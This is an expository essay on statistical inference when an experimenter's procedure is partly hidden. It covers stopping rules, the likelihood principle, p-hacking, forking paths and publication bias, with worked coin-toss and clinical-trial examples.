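# Inferring an experimenter's procedure from reported results: researcher mindset, p-hacking and the strength of evidence

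## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Scientific papers usually describe only part of the work behind their results. The experimenter decided when to stop collecting data, which analyses to run and which results to write up. A reader judging how strongly a result supports its conclusion often has to infer those decisions from the paper. People in both statistics and the philosophy of science disagree about how much the decisions matter.

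In *Probability Theory as Logic*, the physicist E. T. Jaynes (1990) imagined two medical researchers who test the same treatment independently, in different hospitals. Neither would falsify data. One has limited resources and decides beforehand to stop after 100 patients, however many recover. The other has staked his reputation on the treatment and decides to continue until his data show a cure rate definitely above 60 per cent, however many patients that takes. Both stop at 100 patients, with 70 cures each. Jaynes put the usual estimate from such data at 70 per cent, give or take 5 points at one standard deviation, so a true rate of 60 per cent would be about two standard deviations below the observed rate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and artificial intelligence, opened his essay *Beautiful Probability* with this passage, adding that the two control groups presumably had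 equal results as well. The question is whether the two reports deserve equal belief.

The researchers differ in mindset, meaning the beliefs, hopes and intentions that might affect how someone runs an experiment. The first, as far as anyone knows, is just short of money, while the second badly wants the treatment to work. They also differ in procedure, which here means everything the experimenter did, or would have done had the data been different, between asking the question and reporting the answer. Both treated 100 patients and stopped, but if only 55 of those patients had recovered, the first would have reported a cure rate of 55 per cent and the second would have treated another patient. Jaynes wrote that statisticians had already argued for 30 years over whether such a difference should affect anyone's conclusions. They still argue about it, though *A careful look at a commonly cited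 case of purported Bayesian p-hacking* (2026) holds that the two camps are giving valid answers to different questions.

### Measuring what a result is worth

In a Retraction Watch interview, *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016), Ron Wasserstein, executive director of the American Statistical Association (ASA), gave an example small enough to work by hand. Researchers want to know whether a new treatment for a serious disease is better than the current one. They match patients in five pairs and give one patient in each pair the new treatment and the other the current one. Suppose the new treatment does better in all five pairs. We can then compare two hypotheses. The first is that the treatments are equally good, so each has a 50 per cent chance of doing better in any pair. The second is that the new treatment is better and has an 80 per cent chance.

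A prior is the probability a person gives to a hypothesis before taking the evidence into account, and a posterior is the probability after. Say that most new treatments for this disease have failed, and that a sceptical reader therefore gives the "better" hypothesis a prior of 10 per cent and the "equal" hypothesis 90 per cent. Her prior odds are 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable the observation is if one hypothesis is true than if the other is. Five wins out of five have a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 0.328, if the new treatment is better, and of 0.5⁵, or about 0.031, if the two are equal. The ratio is about 10.5. Bayes' theorem then gives a simple rule:

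posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The sceptic's posterior odds are 1/9 × 10.5, or about 1.17 to 1, which is a posterior probability of 54 per cent that the new treatment is better. A reader who began at even odds would end at 10.5 to 1, or about 91 per cent. The two still disagree about the treatment but agree about the likelihood ratio, which separates what the experiment contributed from what each reader believed beforehand. Bayesians (statisticians who treat probabilities as degrees of belief and revise them by this rule) therefore use the ratio to measure the strength of evidence.

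Most published papers give a different number, the p-value. It is the probability, if there were no effect, of a result at least as extreme as the one obtained. Five wins out of five is the most extreme result possible in favour of the new treatment, so the p-value here is 1/32, or about 0.03. That is below 0.05, the conventional threshold for statistical significance. For the sceptical reader, though, the chance that the treatments are equally good is 46 per cent, not 3 per cent. Wasserstein and Lazar warn against confusing the two in *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, which the association approved in January 2016. They write that a p-value describes data in relation to a hypothetical explanation and does not directly measure whether the explanation is true. *Significance testing as perverse probabilistic reasoning* (2011) reports that 246 physicians at two academic hospitals took a short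 quiz on the logic of significance tests, and more than 90 per cent of their answers were wrong.

The phrase "at least as extreme" means that a p-value counts results that never occurred. If the new treatment had won only four of the five pairs, the p-value would be the chance of four wins plus the chance of five, 6/32 or about 0.19. The likelihood ratio for four wins, about 2.6, is based only on the four wins. Now suppose the new treatment won all five pairs, as before, but the researchers would have been just as ready to announce a finding if it had lost all five. Five losses then count as equally extreme, so the p-value doubles to 2/32, or about 0.06, which is above the threshold, even though every patient's outcome is the same. A p-value therefore depends on the whole procedure, including what the researchers would have done with results they didn't get.

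### The three parts of a procedure

A procedure determines when to stop collecting data (the stopping rule), which analyses to run, and what to report. Wasserstein and Lazar say researchers should disclose how many hypotheses they explored, all their decisions about data collection, all the analyses they conducted and all the p-values they computed. Readers seldom get all this information, and they may know one part of a procedure well without knowing the rest.

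When a clinical trial's protocol fixes the number of patients in advance, the reader knows the stopping rule but can't tell from the paper alone whether the researchers tried several definitions of recovery or measured outcomes that they left out. Such omissions are common even in fields that take protocols seriously. *Big little lies* (Stefan and Schönbrodt, 2023) cites a review of randomised trials in Denmark, which found that on average trials incompletely reported 50 per cent of their efficacy outcomes and 65 per cent of their harm outcomes. It also cites an analysis of Cochrane reviews, which are systematic surveys of medical evidence, in which 46.8 per cent of the publications had a major change to their outcome variables since the protocol.

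Laboratory papers often document the analysis better than the rest of the work, but a paper may name the exact test, the software and the final number of animals without explaining how the laboratory arrived at that number. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* describes a sequence that its author, based on conversations with scientists, believes is ordinary. They collect some data, see a difference in the expected direction that falls short of significance, collect more data and test again. If a paper reports 24 animals, a reader cannot tell whether the laboratory planned for 24 or planned for 16 and added eight after the first test fell short. The author's conversations do not show how often this happens.

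A third team might publish an appendix with every outcome it measured, so readers would know that none are missing. But the appendix would look the same if the team had checked the results every week and stopped when they looked good, or had tried three rules for discarding odd measurements before choosing one for the final tables.

The statistician Andrew Gelman, who was a member of the ASA's committee, argued that even a full record of what a team did is not enough for a valid p-value. In *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values* (2016), he objected that the ASA statement required knowing only how many analyses the researchers had conducted and how they had selected them. He argued that one also has to know how they would have coded, excluded and analysed the data if the data had been different. This is harder to find out, because the researchers may not know themselves.

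### P-hacking, forking paths and publication bias

P-hacking is trying several analyses or samples and reporting one because it gives the wanted result, whether or not the researcher means to mislead. The psychologist Dorothy Bishop gives a simple example in her lecture *The psychology of experimental psychologists*. Researchers suspect that executive function (roughly, the ability to plan and to control one's attention) is correlated with a certain kind of learning, and they have four measures of executive function. If there is no association, each of the four correlations has a 95 per cent chance of being non-significant. The chance that all four are non-significant is 0.95⁴, or 81.5 per cent, so there is an 18.5 per cent chance that at least one will be significant. The researchers then report only the significant one, and readers will take the chance of a false positive to have been 5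 per cent or less.

Bishop's figure assumes that the four tests are independent, but four measures of one ability would probably be correlated, which would lower it. Stefan and Schönbrodt simulated the practice on data with no real effect. The false-positive rate rose to roughly 40 per cent with ten uncorrelated outcomes to choose from, and it was lower when the outcomes were correlated or fewer. But Bishop points out that researchers can raise the chance of a false positive again by dropping outliers, rescoring a test or splitting the sample by age or sex.

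Forking paths are analysis choices that would have gone differently with different data, even if the researcher ran only one analysis. The name comes from *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013), which illustrates the idea with an imaginary study of Democrats and Republicans. The participants take a short mathematics test, worded for some in terms of health care and for others in terms of the military, and the theory is that each party's supporters will do better in the setting that suits their politics. Suppose the researcher looks at the data, sees the pattern only among men, runs a single test on the men and reports it accurately. The result fits the theory, since men may be more ideological. But a pattern only among women would also have fitted, since women may be more sensitive to context, and she would then have tested the women instead. Because so many different patterns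 could have counted as support, the chance of finding something significant was well above 5 per cent from the start.

Gelman and Loken observe that researchers tend to take this criticism as an accusation that they ran many tests and kept the best. They reply, often truthfully, that they ran only one. That reply would answer the criticism if they had fixed the details of the test before seeing the data, but nobody claimed to have done so in the disputes Gelman and Loken describe.

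Publication bias is the greater chance of publication for studies with certain results, usually statistically significant ones. Robert Rosenthal described the extreme case in 1979, in which journals contain the 5 per cent of studies that reached significance by chance and the other 95 per cent sit in file drawers (quoted in *A critical appraisal of epidemiological studies comes from basic knowledge*). Editors and reviewers cause some of this bias by preferring positive findings, and scientists, as Stefan and Schönbrodt note, add to it by never submitting negative ones. The same preference can affect which results scientists publish from a single study. Phillips (2004), in *Publication bias in situ*, argued that this selection distorts the literature in much the same way as the file drawer but receives far less attention. Selective reporting, the broader term for both, means reporting some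 results and not others depending on how they came out.

None of this requires dishonesty. There is usually more than one defensible way to analyse a dataset, and Stefan and Schönbrodt point out that this leaves room for motivated reasoning that the researcher sincerely finds convincing. Someone who discards an outlier may have a good reason, but might never have looked for it if the outlier had helped their case. A scientist who doesn't publish a null result may just think it dull. In a later post, *People are missing the point on Wansink* (2018), Gelman wrote that talk of p-hacking leads critics to impute bad intent to honest people, and leads researchers who know they have not cheated to conclude that their work must be sound.

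### The data and the report

In Jaynes's example, we know that both researchers report all their data, 100 patients and 70 cures each. Real papers don't come with that guarantee. A commenter on *Beautiful Probability* imagined a third researcher, who never falsifies a record but may leave out whole studies. He treats 100 patients and publishes if he cures more than 60. Otherwise he discards the study and starts a new one with the same treatment. Eventually he publishes 70 cures in 100 patients. His paper reads exactly like the other two, but he may have treated 100 people or 2,000.

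A report carries the same information as the experimenter's data if the experimenter would have reported everything regardless of the outcome. Otherwise the report depends on both the data and someone's rule for selecting from them, and the reader sees neither separately. She then needs the likelihood ratio for the report, which compares how probable it was under each hypothesis that a paper reporting this result would reach her. Those probabilities can be very different from the probabilities of 70 cures among one particular group of 100 patients. How much she should discount the evidence depends on the selection rule.

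Changing the statistical method does not remove the problem. *Of course Bayesian inference is susceptible to p-hacking* (2025) describes an experimenter who makes many independent measurements, each of a different quantity, and cherry-picks which to report. Each posterior is unobjectionable on its own, but a reader who takes the reported measurements for the whole experiment will be misled, even though no p-value was used. Gelman similarly complains that people can twist confidence intervals and Bayesian measures of evidence, even inadvertently, so that weak evidence looks strong.

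The commenter who invented the third researcher noted that this researcher does not lie about the study he does publish. An outsider who reads only that study often cannot tell him from the other two. Jaynes asked what to conclude from the complete data of two researchers who had planned to stop in different ways. The third researcher's paper raises the separate problem of what to conclude from a selected report. A reader who has only the published result, 70 cures in 100 patients, does not know which problem she faces.

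## When all the data are reported: stopping rules and the likelihood principle

Jaynes's two researchers report every patient they treated, so they differ only in how they planned to decide when to stop. Coin flips give a smaller example of the same problem, with p-values simple enough to work out by hand.

Suppose a woman tosses a coin 12 times and gets 9 heads and 3 tails, with a tail on the last toss. She suspects that the coin favours heads. She may have planned to toss it 12 times, or to keep tossing until the third tail.

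If she planned 12 tosses, the results at least as extreme as hers are those with 9 or more heads. Of the 4,096 equally likely sequences of 12 tosses of a fair coin, 220 have 9 heads, 66 have 10, 12 have 11 and one has 12, so the one-sided p-value is 299/4096, or 0.073. If she planned to stop at the third tail, the results at least as extreme are those in which the third tail comes on the twelfth toss or later. That happens when the first 11 tosses include at most two tails, as they do in 1 + 11 + 55 = 67 of the 2,048 possible sequences, so the p-value is 67/2048, or 0.033. The result is therefore significant at the 0.05 level only under the second plan. Fletcher (2023), in *The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability*, gets the same figures for a catch of 9 white-eyed and 3 red-eyed fruit flies.

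If θ is the coin's chance of heads, the probability of 9 heads under the 12-toss plan is 220 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³. Under the plan to stop at the third tail, it is 55 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³, because the last toss has to be a tail and only the other two tails can fall anywhere among the first 11. Each expression, as a function of θ with the data held fixed, is called a likelihood. The first is four times the second at every value of θ, so the factor of four cancels when any two values of θ are compared. The likelihood ratio for a coin with a 75 per cent chance of heads against a fair coin is (0.75⁹ × 0.25³)/0.5¹², or about 4.8, under both plans.

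The same reasoning applies to Jaynes's example. If each patient has the same chance θ of recovery, independently of the others, any particular sequence of 70 cures and 30 failures has probability θ⁷⁰(1 − θ)³⁰. The researcher who was waiting for a good cure rate decided after every patient whether to stop, but θ affected that decision only through the results he had already seen. His rule excludes some orderings, because a very good early run would have ended his trial sooner. This lowers the number multiplying θ⁷⁰(1 − θ)³⁰, as it fell from 220 to 55 for the coin, but the number again cancels in the likelihood ratio. The ratio for a true cure rate of 70 per cent against 60 per cent is about 8.7 from either report, so both should change a Bayesian reader's beliefs by the same amount.

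Phenomenal World's *Who cares about stopping rules?* (2018), which collects arguments on both sides and warns that about half of its text is false, describes an experimenter who tosses a coin until heads outnumber tails. This happens only on toss 101, with 51 heads and 50 tails. A coin with a 60 per cent chance of heads is 1.5 times as likely to produce that exact sequence as a coin with a 60 per cent chance of tails, whether the experimenter followed this rule or planned 101 tosses. Many people still feel that the long wait must count for something. One argument in the article is that it makes the coin more likely to favour tails, even though the same sequence from 101 planned tosses would point slightly towards heads. The wait is evidence against a strong bias towards heads, but the 50 tails in the record already account for it.

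### The two principles

Fletcher states the general condition by splitting the probability of a result into two factors:

P(data, stopping at n | θ) = g(data | θ) × s(stopping at n | data)

Here g describes how the observations arise and s describes how the experimenter decides to stop. A stopping rule is noninformative if s does not depend on θ and learning the rule gives no other information about θ. Under the stopping rule principle, two experiments that yield the same data and differ only in their noninformative stopping rules provide the same evidence.

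According to the wider likelihood principle, all the evidence an experiment provides about θ lies in the likelihood function, so results with proportional likelihoods are equally good evidence. The stopping rule principle follows, because a noninformative stopping rule only multiplies the likelihood by a constant. Fletcher cites Allan Birnbaum (1962) and James Berger and Robert Wolpert (1988) for this.

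Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage had spelled out the practical consequence for psychologists in 1963. In their view an experimenter doesn't need a plan at all. He may stop when he is tired, when the telephone rings, when the money runs out, or when he has a casual impression that the data are good enough. The only exception they could think of was a joke, about a naturalist who wants to count the lions that drink at a watering hole, but lions chase him away before he sees any drink. His count of zero is poor evidence that no lions drink there, because the number of lions affected when he stopped. (A researcher's choice of rule can also be informative in a less comic way, if it reveals something he knew about the treatment.)

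Edwards, Lindman and Savage stated their principle for stopping criteria that are sure to be met eventually. Ryan Giordano, in *Of course Bayesian inference is susceptible to p-hacking*, notes that later writers often omit this condition or put it in a footnote. The criterion used by Jaynes's hopeful researcher does not satisfy it, since a treatment that cures half its patients may never show a cure rate definitely above 60 per cent. The calculation for his 100 patients still holds if readers would have heard about the trial even had it continued without meeting the criterion.

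### Testing until something is significant

Suppose a researcher is testing a treatment that does nothing. After the first batch of patients, he has a 5 per cent chance of a p-value below 0.05. If he doesn't get one, he collects a second batch so much larger than the first that the early patients hardly affect the total, which gives him another, almost independent, 5 per cent chance. He continues in this way with ever larger batches. After m looks at the data, the chance that he still has no significant result is about 0.95ᵐ, which is 49 per cent after 14 looks and less than 5 per cent after 60. If he never stops, he is certain to reach significance eventually. Statisticians call this sampling to a foregone conclusion.

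No real researcher could collect those batches, but a limited version is easy. In *Frequentist Statistics are Frequently Subjective*, Yudkowsky simulated an experimenter who tosses a fair coin up to 500 times and checks the p-value as he goes. The experimenter reached p < 0.05 at some point in 30 per cent of runs, and p < 0.01 in 9 per cent. A single extra look at the data raises the false-positive rate less. Fletcher cites simulations by Simmons and colleagues (2011) in which researchers collected 20 observations in each of two conditions and added 10 more to each if the result was not yet significant. This raised the false-positive rate by about half.

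These errors arise because the researcher calculates his p-value as if he had fixed the sample size in advance. A test that allows for the actual rule keeps its stated error rate, so collecting data until they look favourable misleads a reader of p-values only if she doesn't know about it. Phenomenal World gives the example of a researcher who plans to toss a coin until there are 10 more heads than tails, or until toss 100 if that comes first. If he calculates the p-value under that rule, he rejects a fair coin 4.3 per cent of the time, compared with 4.1 per cent for a plan of exactly 20 tosses.

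### A limit on misleading likelihood ratios

Likelihood ratios behave differently. Suppose the null hypothesis is true, and someone keeps collecting data in the hope that the likelihood ratio for one particular rival, chosen beforehand, will reach some number k. List every sequence of results at which the ratio would reach k for the first time. By definition, each such sequence is at least k times as probable under the rival as under the null, so

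P(sequence | null) ≤ P(sequence | rival) / k

No two sequences on the list can both occur, because each ends the first time the ratio reaches k. Their probabilities under the rival therefore add up to at most 1, so their probabilities under the null add up to at most 1/k. If the null is true, he has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching a ratio of 20, and at most a 1 per cent chance of reaching 100, however long he persists.

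Yudkowsky's simulations agree with this. He simulated runs of up to 500 tosses of a fair coin and tested the rival hypothesis that the coin had a 55 per cent chance of heads. The likelihood ratio favouring the 55 per cent hypothesis reached 20 in 3.2 per cent of runs and 100 in 0.3 per cent, though he warned that he had not spent long on the program. Fletcher traces related limits for Bayesian posteriors to Savage, Kerridge (1963), Cornfield (1970), and Kadane and colleagues (1996).

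The limit applies only if one of the two hypotheses being compared is true. *Five Bayesian Intuitions for the Stopping Rule Principle*, a Bayesian Spectacles post by Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and colleagues, illustrates this with three generated data sets that contained no effect. In a Bayesian comparison of "no effect" with "some effect", support for "no effect" grew steadily as the data came in, and a researcher waiting for the opposite result would probably never have got it. They also compared "the effect is positive" with "the effect is negative", which were both false and equally far from the truth. That ratio wandered as a p-value does, so a patient researcher could have stopped when it favoured whichever answer he liked.

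A similar gap lets some Bayesians sample to a foregone conclusion, as the statistician Peter Armitage remarked in 1959. If a Bayesian treats every size of effect, from minus infinity to infinity, as equally plausible, the resulting 95 per cent interval for an average will usually coincide with the conventional confidence interval. A researcher who can keep sampling until p < 0.05 can then also keep sampling until the Bayesian interval excludes zero. The limit does not apply here because such a prior gives no positive probability to an effect of exactly zero.

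### The error-statistical objection

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of science, is the best-known defender of the view that the stopping rule is part of the evidence. In her account, data support a hypothesis only if they come from a test that the hypothesis would probably have failed if it were false. A researcher who was determined to continue until he found support has not run such a test. Mayo and Michael Kruse (2001) argue that such a foregone conclusion is only the extreme case. They are more concerned that, in ordinary cases, ignoring stopping rules can lead to a high probability of error that is not reflected in how the data are interpreted.

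Phenomenal World illustrates this way of thinking with a Tetris-playing machine guaranteed to score over 100 in 95 per cent of games. Strangely, the machine plays differently when it rains, but the buyer paid for the guarantee, and that holds in any weather. Similarly, a significance test can give different results on the same data under different stopping rules, but it will rarely reject a true null hypothesis, whatever the rule.

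Bayesians can dismiss this argument by saying that they never wanted the guarantee. Fletcher tries to block that reply by stating the objection in terms that both camps accept. He defines an experiment's unreliability as its probability of supporting a hypothesis when some alternative is true. In his example, the proportion of white-eyed flies is either 50 or 60 per cent, and an experimenter catches flies until the evidence favours 60 per cent or he has caught seven. If the true proportion is 50 per cent, he has a 73 per cent chance of ending with evidence for 60 per cent. A colleague who planned to catch only one fly has a 50 per cent chance. If the first fly has white eyes, both stop with identical data, and under the stopping rule principle they have identical evidence. Fletcher thinks such a large difference in reliability should matter.

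The 73 per cent is less alarming because the experimenter gets so little support in those cases. If the first fly is white-eyed, the likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. If he stops later the ratio is lower, down to 1.06 when he gets support only on the seventh fly. Ratios this close to 1 would hardly change a Bayesian's mind. In the other 27 per cent of cases the ratio ends at 0.71 or below, which is stronger evidence, and for the right hypothesis. Fletcher's measure depends on how often the evidence favours the wrong hypothesis, but not on how strongly. He does allow the threshold for support to vary with the context, and for high thresholds the 1/k limit keeps the unreliability low.

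Fletcher notes that everyone in the debate thinks reliability matters when planning an experiment. A Bayesian, for example, can refuse to fund a study that has a large chance of misleading people. The two sides disagree about what to conclude from a study after someone has run it.

### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian will say that once we know which flies turned up, the probability that the design would mislead us no longer matters. That probability was an average over everything that could have happened, including results that we now know did not occur. In the Phenomenal World example, an observer watching films of two coin-tossing experiments with different stopping rules would see the same sequence of heads and tails in each. If the stopping rules affected the evidence, she would have to ask the experimenters about their intentions before she could say which of them had evidence against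 a fair coin.

Bayesian updating also works one observation at a time. The posterior after 99 patients becomes the prior for the hundredth. The reader can make each update without knowing whether another patient will follow, so the decision to stop does not enter the calculation.

Wagenmakers, Quentin Gronau and Joachim Vandekerckhove wrote their five intuitions to make this conclusion feel natural to people trained in conventional statistics. They point out that a detective never adjusts his assessment of the clues to allow for when he plans to close the investigation. A child learning to speak, a spam filter and a cat trying to get out of a puzzle box also learn without considering a stopping rule. Almost every creature must learn from continuous feedback, and they joke that only frequentist statisticians, who interpret probabilities as long-run frequencies and use methods such as the p-value,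 worry about the stopping rule. The comparison makes the principle seem less strange, but it doesn't settle the dispute. A detective who stops as soon as he feels sure may well accuse too many innocent people, and his superiors would want to know how often he does so.

Bayesians also answer the charge of subjectivity by arguing that frequentist methods are subjective too. A p-value depends on results that never occurred, so someone has to choose which ones to include, and experts can disagree. *Frequentist Statistics are Frequently Subjective* cites a report by Colin Begg on a medical trial for which different analyses gave significance levels of 0.001, 0.051, 0.083, 0.28 and 0.62.

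I think the Bayesians have the better argument when a reader has all the data from one experiment and wants to know about θ, because the experimenter's plan doesn't make the observed tosses more probable under one value of θ than another. But a journal or regulator that must set a rule for hundreds of researchers has reason to care about the proportion of false claims that will get through, which depends on how those researchers decide when to stop.

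### Can anyone hack a likelihood?

Yudkowsky makes a bolder claim in a dialogue about the replication crisis, the discovery that many published findings fail when other researchers repeat the work. His Bayesian character says that likelihood functions have no equivalent of p-hacking, and that nobody can use them to deceive a reader except by lying about the data or omitting some. Later the character says that only outright lying could deceive the reader. The earlier version is right, because someone who tosses ten coins and shows only the heads can mislead the reader without lying about any of them.

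The argument for the claim is a theorem. For any hypothesis H and possible result e,

P(H) = P(H | e) × P(e) + P(H | not e) × P(not e)

The reader's prior is thus the average of the posteriors she might reach, weighted by how probable she thinks each one is. If a study is likely to raise her credence in H slightly, there must be a smaller chance that it will lower it by more. An experimenter who reports everything therefore cannot design a study that she expects, on average, to move her in his favour.

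But he may not need to move her on average. Suppose a regulator approves any drug whose likelihood ratio reaches 20. The experimenter then cares only about the chance of reaching 20, which he can raise by choosing when to stop. If the coin is fair and the rival hypothesis is 55 per cent heads, someone who makes 500 tosses and looks once has about a 0.7 per cent chance of a ratio of 20 or more. Yudkowsky's persistent experimenter, who could stop at any point up to 500, reached it in 3.2 per cent of runs, more than four times as often but still within the 5 per cent limit. Using the ratio as a pass mark therefore gives experimenters a reason to be persistent, but this isn't a problem for a reader who uses the ratio to revise her own odds.

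Gelman, in *Stopping rules and Bayesian analysis*, blames thresholds too. He isn't bothered by researchers who keep adding data until they find a result. He thinks most of the trouble comes from combining Bayesian inference with a non-Bayesian decision rule, such as acting whenever a 95 per cent interval excludes zero. A proper decision would weigh gains and losses. One of his commenters replied that gains and losses can themselves produce a threshold. If prescribing a useful drug gains 5 points and prescribing a harmful one loses 95, one should prescribe the drug exactly when the probability that it is useful exceeds 95 per cent. Gelman thought those values made no sense, but another commenter thought a real case with that structure would not be hard to find. Even with such a threshold, a reader whose prior and model are sound will make mistakes at the rate she agreed to accept.

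### Choosing the rival after seeing the data

The limit of 1/k also holds only if the experimenter chooses the rival hypothesis in advance. Suppose someone tosses a coin 10,000 times and gets 5,100 heads, which gives a two-sided p-value a little under 0.05. If the rival chosen in advance was a coin with a 55 per cent chance of heads, the likelihood ratio is about 13 trillion to 1 in favour of the fair coin. But an experimenter who chooses the rival afterwards can pick 51 per cent, which matches the observed proportion exactly, and report a ratio of 7.4 to 1 against the fair coin.

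He can get a much larger ratio if he keeps collecting data. For large samples, the likelihood ratio of the best-fitting rival to the null hypothesis is about e^(z²/2), where z is the number of standard deviations between the observed result and the one the null predicts. A p-value of 0.001 corresponds to a z of about 3.3 and a ratio of more than 200. A persistent researcher can eventually get a p-value as small as he likes, so he can also get a ratio as large as he likes, provided he chooses the rival after he stops collecting data. The headline ratio is the only misleading part of his paper, which reports the true data and the correct likelihood function in full.

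In an extreme case from Yudkowsky's dialogue, a fair coin is tossed 20 times. Whatever the result, the hypothesis that someone rigged the coin to give exactly that sequence has a likelihood ratio of about a million to 1 (2²⁰) over the hypothesis that it is fair. Nobody should believe that hypothesis, because it was one of about a million such hypotheses. Before the tosses, it should have had no more than about a millionth of whatever probability we gave to rigging, and this low prior cancels the advantage from the likelihood ratio.

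The same remedy works for a coin of unknown bias. A Bayesian spreads the prior over all the rivals and averages their likelihoods instead of choosing the best one. For the original 9 heads and 3 tails, the best rival gives a ratio of 4.8 against the fair coin, while an average over every chance of heads from 0 to 100 per cent, weighted equally, gives only 1.4. For 5,100 heads in 10,000 tosses, averaging reverses the direction of the evidence and gives a ratio of about 11 in favour of the fair coin. Most of the rivals in the average have a chance of heads very far from 51 per cent, and the few that fit well carry little weight. The averaged rival is a single hypothesis that assigns a definite probability to every sequence, so the 1/k limit applies to it in full.

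The weakness of this approach is that the ratio depends on the choice of spread. If the rival hypothesis covers only the range from 48 to 52 per cent, perhaps because nobody thinks a coin could be further off than that, the same 5,100 heads give a ratio of about 2.3 against the fair coin. Both spreads are easy to defend. A researcher could therefore try several and report the one he likes, which would be a Bayesian form of p-hacking, but a reader with the raw data can recalculate the ratio using her own spread.

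### Why simulations seem to show bias

People who doubt this often write a simulation. They set the true effect to zero, let one simulated researcher stop whenever the Bayesian analysis looks convincing, make another wait for the full sample, and count each one's mistakes. A commenter on a later Gelman blog post about the subject reported that stopping early could make the wrong conclusion more than 15 times as likely. Another commenter, Carlos Ungil, accepted the result but denied that it showed a fault in Bayesian inference.

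A simple experiment shows how both could be right. An experimenter tosses a coin, stops if it lands heads, and otherwise tosses it once more. Under a prior that makes every chance of heads equally plausible, the Bayesian estimate of that chance (the posterior mean) is 2/3 after a head, 1/2 after a tail and a head, and 1/4 after two tails. If the coin is fair, these results have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the estimates average about 0.52. They would average exactly 0.50 if the experimenter always tossed twice. Stopping early seems to have biased the estimates towards heads.

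But the Bayesian did not know that the coin was fair. We can check her estimates on her own terms by drawing coins from her prior, under which every chance of heads is equally likely, and running the same experiment on each. Half the coins will give a head at once, a sixth will give a tail and then a head, and a third will give two tails. Her estimates now average exactly 0.50, the same as the prior mean. Among the coins that gave an immediate head, the average chance of heads is 2/3, as she estimated. The simulations that show bias fix the chance of heads and average over data sets, whereas the Bayesian wants to average over the possible chances of heads given the one data set she has.

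Jeffrey Rouder (2014), whose paper Ungil recommended, ran the check this way for competing hypotheses and found that posterior odds kept their meaning under early stopping. If half of all coins are fair and half have a 55 per cent chance of heads, about one coin in 21 will be fair among the experiments that stop at a ratio of 20. The critic replied that an effect is either there or not, and that the truth is not drawn anew from the researcher's prior before each study. Ungil answered that a prior describes what someone knows about a fixed quantity and does not require that quantity to be drawn at random.

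That answer is correct, but the critic's stronger point was that the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the prior. Suppose a researcher gives even odds to the biased coin when only one coin in a hundred is biased. After a ratio of 20 he will be 95 per cent sure of the bias, when the right figure is about 17 per cent. He would make the same mistake with a ratio of 20 from a fixed sample, but if he stops as soon as he reaches that ratio, he will get more such results and so be wrong more often. Commenters on Gelman's post added that many psychologists use their software's default priors, which nobody proposed as a description of what is known about the effect.

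A wrong model can cause subtler errors. The calculation for Jaynes's researchers assumed that every patient had the same chance of recovery, which made the order of the cures irrelevant. If the cure rate drifts, perhaps because healthier patients arrive in the summer, the researcher who waits for a good total will tend to stop at the end of a good stretch. Gelman advises ignoring a data-dependent stopping rule only if the model includes time. A reader asked him about an early trial of the AIDS drug AZT. The investigators had ended it before the planned 24 weeks because 19 patients on placebo had died, compared with only one on the drug. Gelman thought that stopping was legitimate but made the conclusions somewhat less robust. The data could show that AZT saved lives over those first months, but a model that assumed a constant benefit would have provided little evidence about whether the benefit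 would last.

Gelman gives Bayesians another reason to record their stopping rule. To check a model, they often simulate new data from it and see whether the real data look out of place. The simulated experiments have to stop by the same rule as the real one, or the comparison will be wrong.

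## When only some results are reported: how to calculate the discount

Suppose a woman wants to convince a friend that her coin favours heads. She tosses it ten times, gets four heads and six tails, and shows him only the heads. If he assumes she tossed it only four times, he calculates a likelihood ratio of about 5.1 in favour of a coin with a 75 per cent chance of heads, because that coin gives four heads in four tosses with probability 0.316 and a fair coin with probability 0.0625. All ten tosses together give a ratio of 0.079, which is nearly 13 to 1 in favour of the fair coin.

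Her friend doesn't know which ratio to use, because he doesn't know what she did. He needs the likelihood ratio for her report. To find the probability of the report under each hypothesis, he lists the procedures she might have used and adds up their contributions:

P(report | H) = Σ P(procedure | H) × P(report | H, procedure)

People usually choose a procedure without knowing which hypothesis is true, so P(procedure | H) is usually the same for every H. Say the friend thinks it equally likely that she tossed the coin four times and showed everything, or tossed it ten times and showed only the heads. The probability of exactly four heads in ten tosses is 0.205 for a fair coin and 0.016 for the biased coin. The probability of the report is therefore ½ × 0.0625 + ½ × 0.205 = 0.134 if the coin is fair and ½ × 0.316 + ½ × 0.016 = 0.166 if it is biased. The likelihood ratio is 1.24, so the four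 heads give him almost no evidence that the coin is biased.

This is well below 2.6, the simple average of 5.1 and 0.079. A fair coin produces exactly four heads far more often in ten tosses than in four, so the procedure of tossing ten times and hiding the tails contributes most of the 0.134.

### Filters that cancel

Selection doesn't always call for a discount. Imagine a clinical trial that everyone knows about, whose sponsor will publish the full data if the result is significant and nothing otherwise. Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, write p(x) for the probability that a result x reaches print. If the true effect is θ, the probability of reading about result x is then

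p(x) × f(x | θ)

where f(x | θ) is the probability of the result itself. Because p(x) depends only on the result, it is the same for every θ and cancels in the likelihood ratio, as the constants from the stopping rules did. A reader who sees the significant result can take it at face value. She would have learned something from the sponsor's silence too, had the trial failed.

The filter stops cancelling when the experimenter can try again without anyone knowing. The researcher who discards any trial with 60 or fewer cures, and then starts another, will publish eventually whether or not his treatment is any good. The reader therefore learns nothing from the fact that he published, and has to divide it out:

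P(x | published, θ) = p(x) × f(x | θ) / P(a trial gets published | θ)

If the treatment cures 70 per cent of patients, about 98 per cent of his trials will have more than 60 cures. If it cures 60 per cent, about 46 per cent will. Before the discount, 70 cures in 100 patients give a likelihood ratio of 8.7 for a 70 per cent cure rate against 60 per cent. Reported in his paper, the same result gives 8.7 × 0.46/0.98, or about 4.1. The discount is much larger against a cure rate of 50 per cent, because only 1.8 per cent of his trials would then pass and he would need an average of 57 trials to get a paper. The ratio falls from about 3,700 to 67.

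Andrews and Kasy show that the reader needs no discount when a journal filters studies of many unrelated treatments, meaning that results for one treatment are not evidence about the others. Her posterior after seeing a published result is the same as if the journal published everything. Treatments that work are more likely to get into the journal, which raises the prior for any treatment she reads about. This increase exactly offsets the division by the probability of publication. If all the studies measure one common effect, the prior does not rise and the discount still applies.

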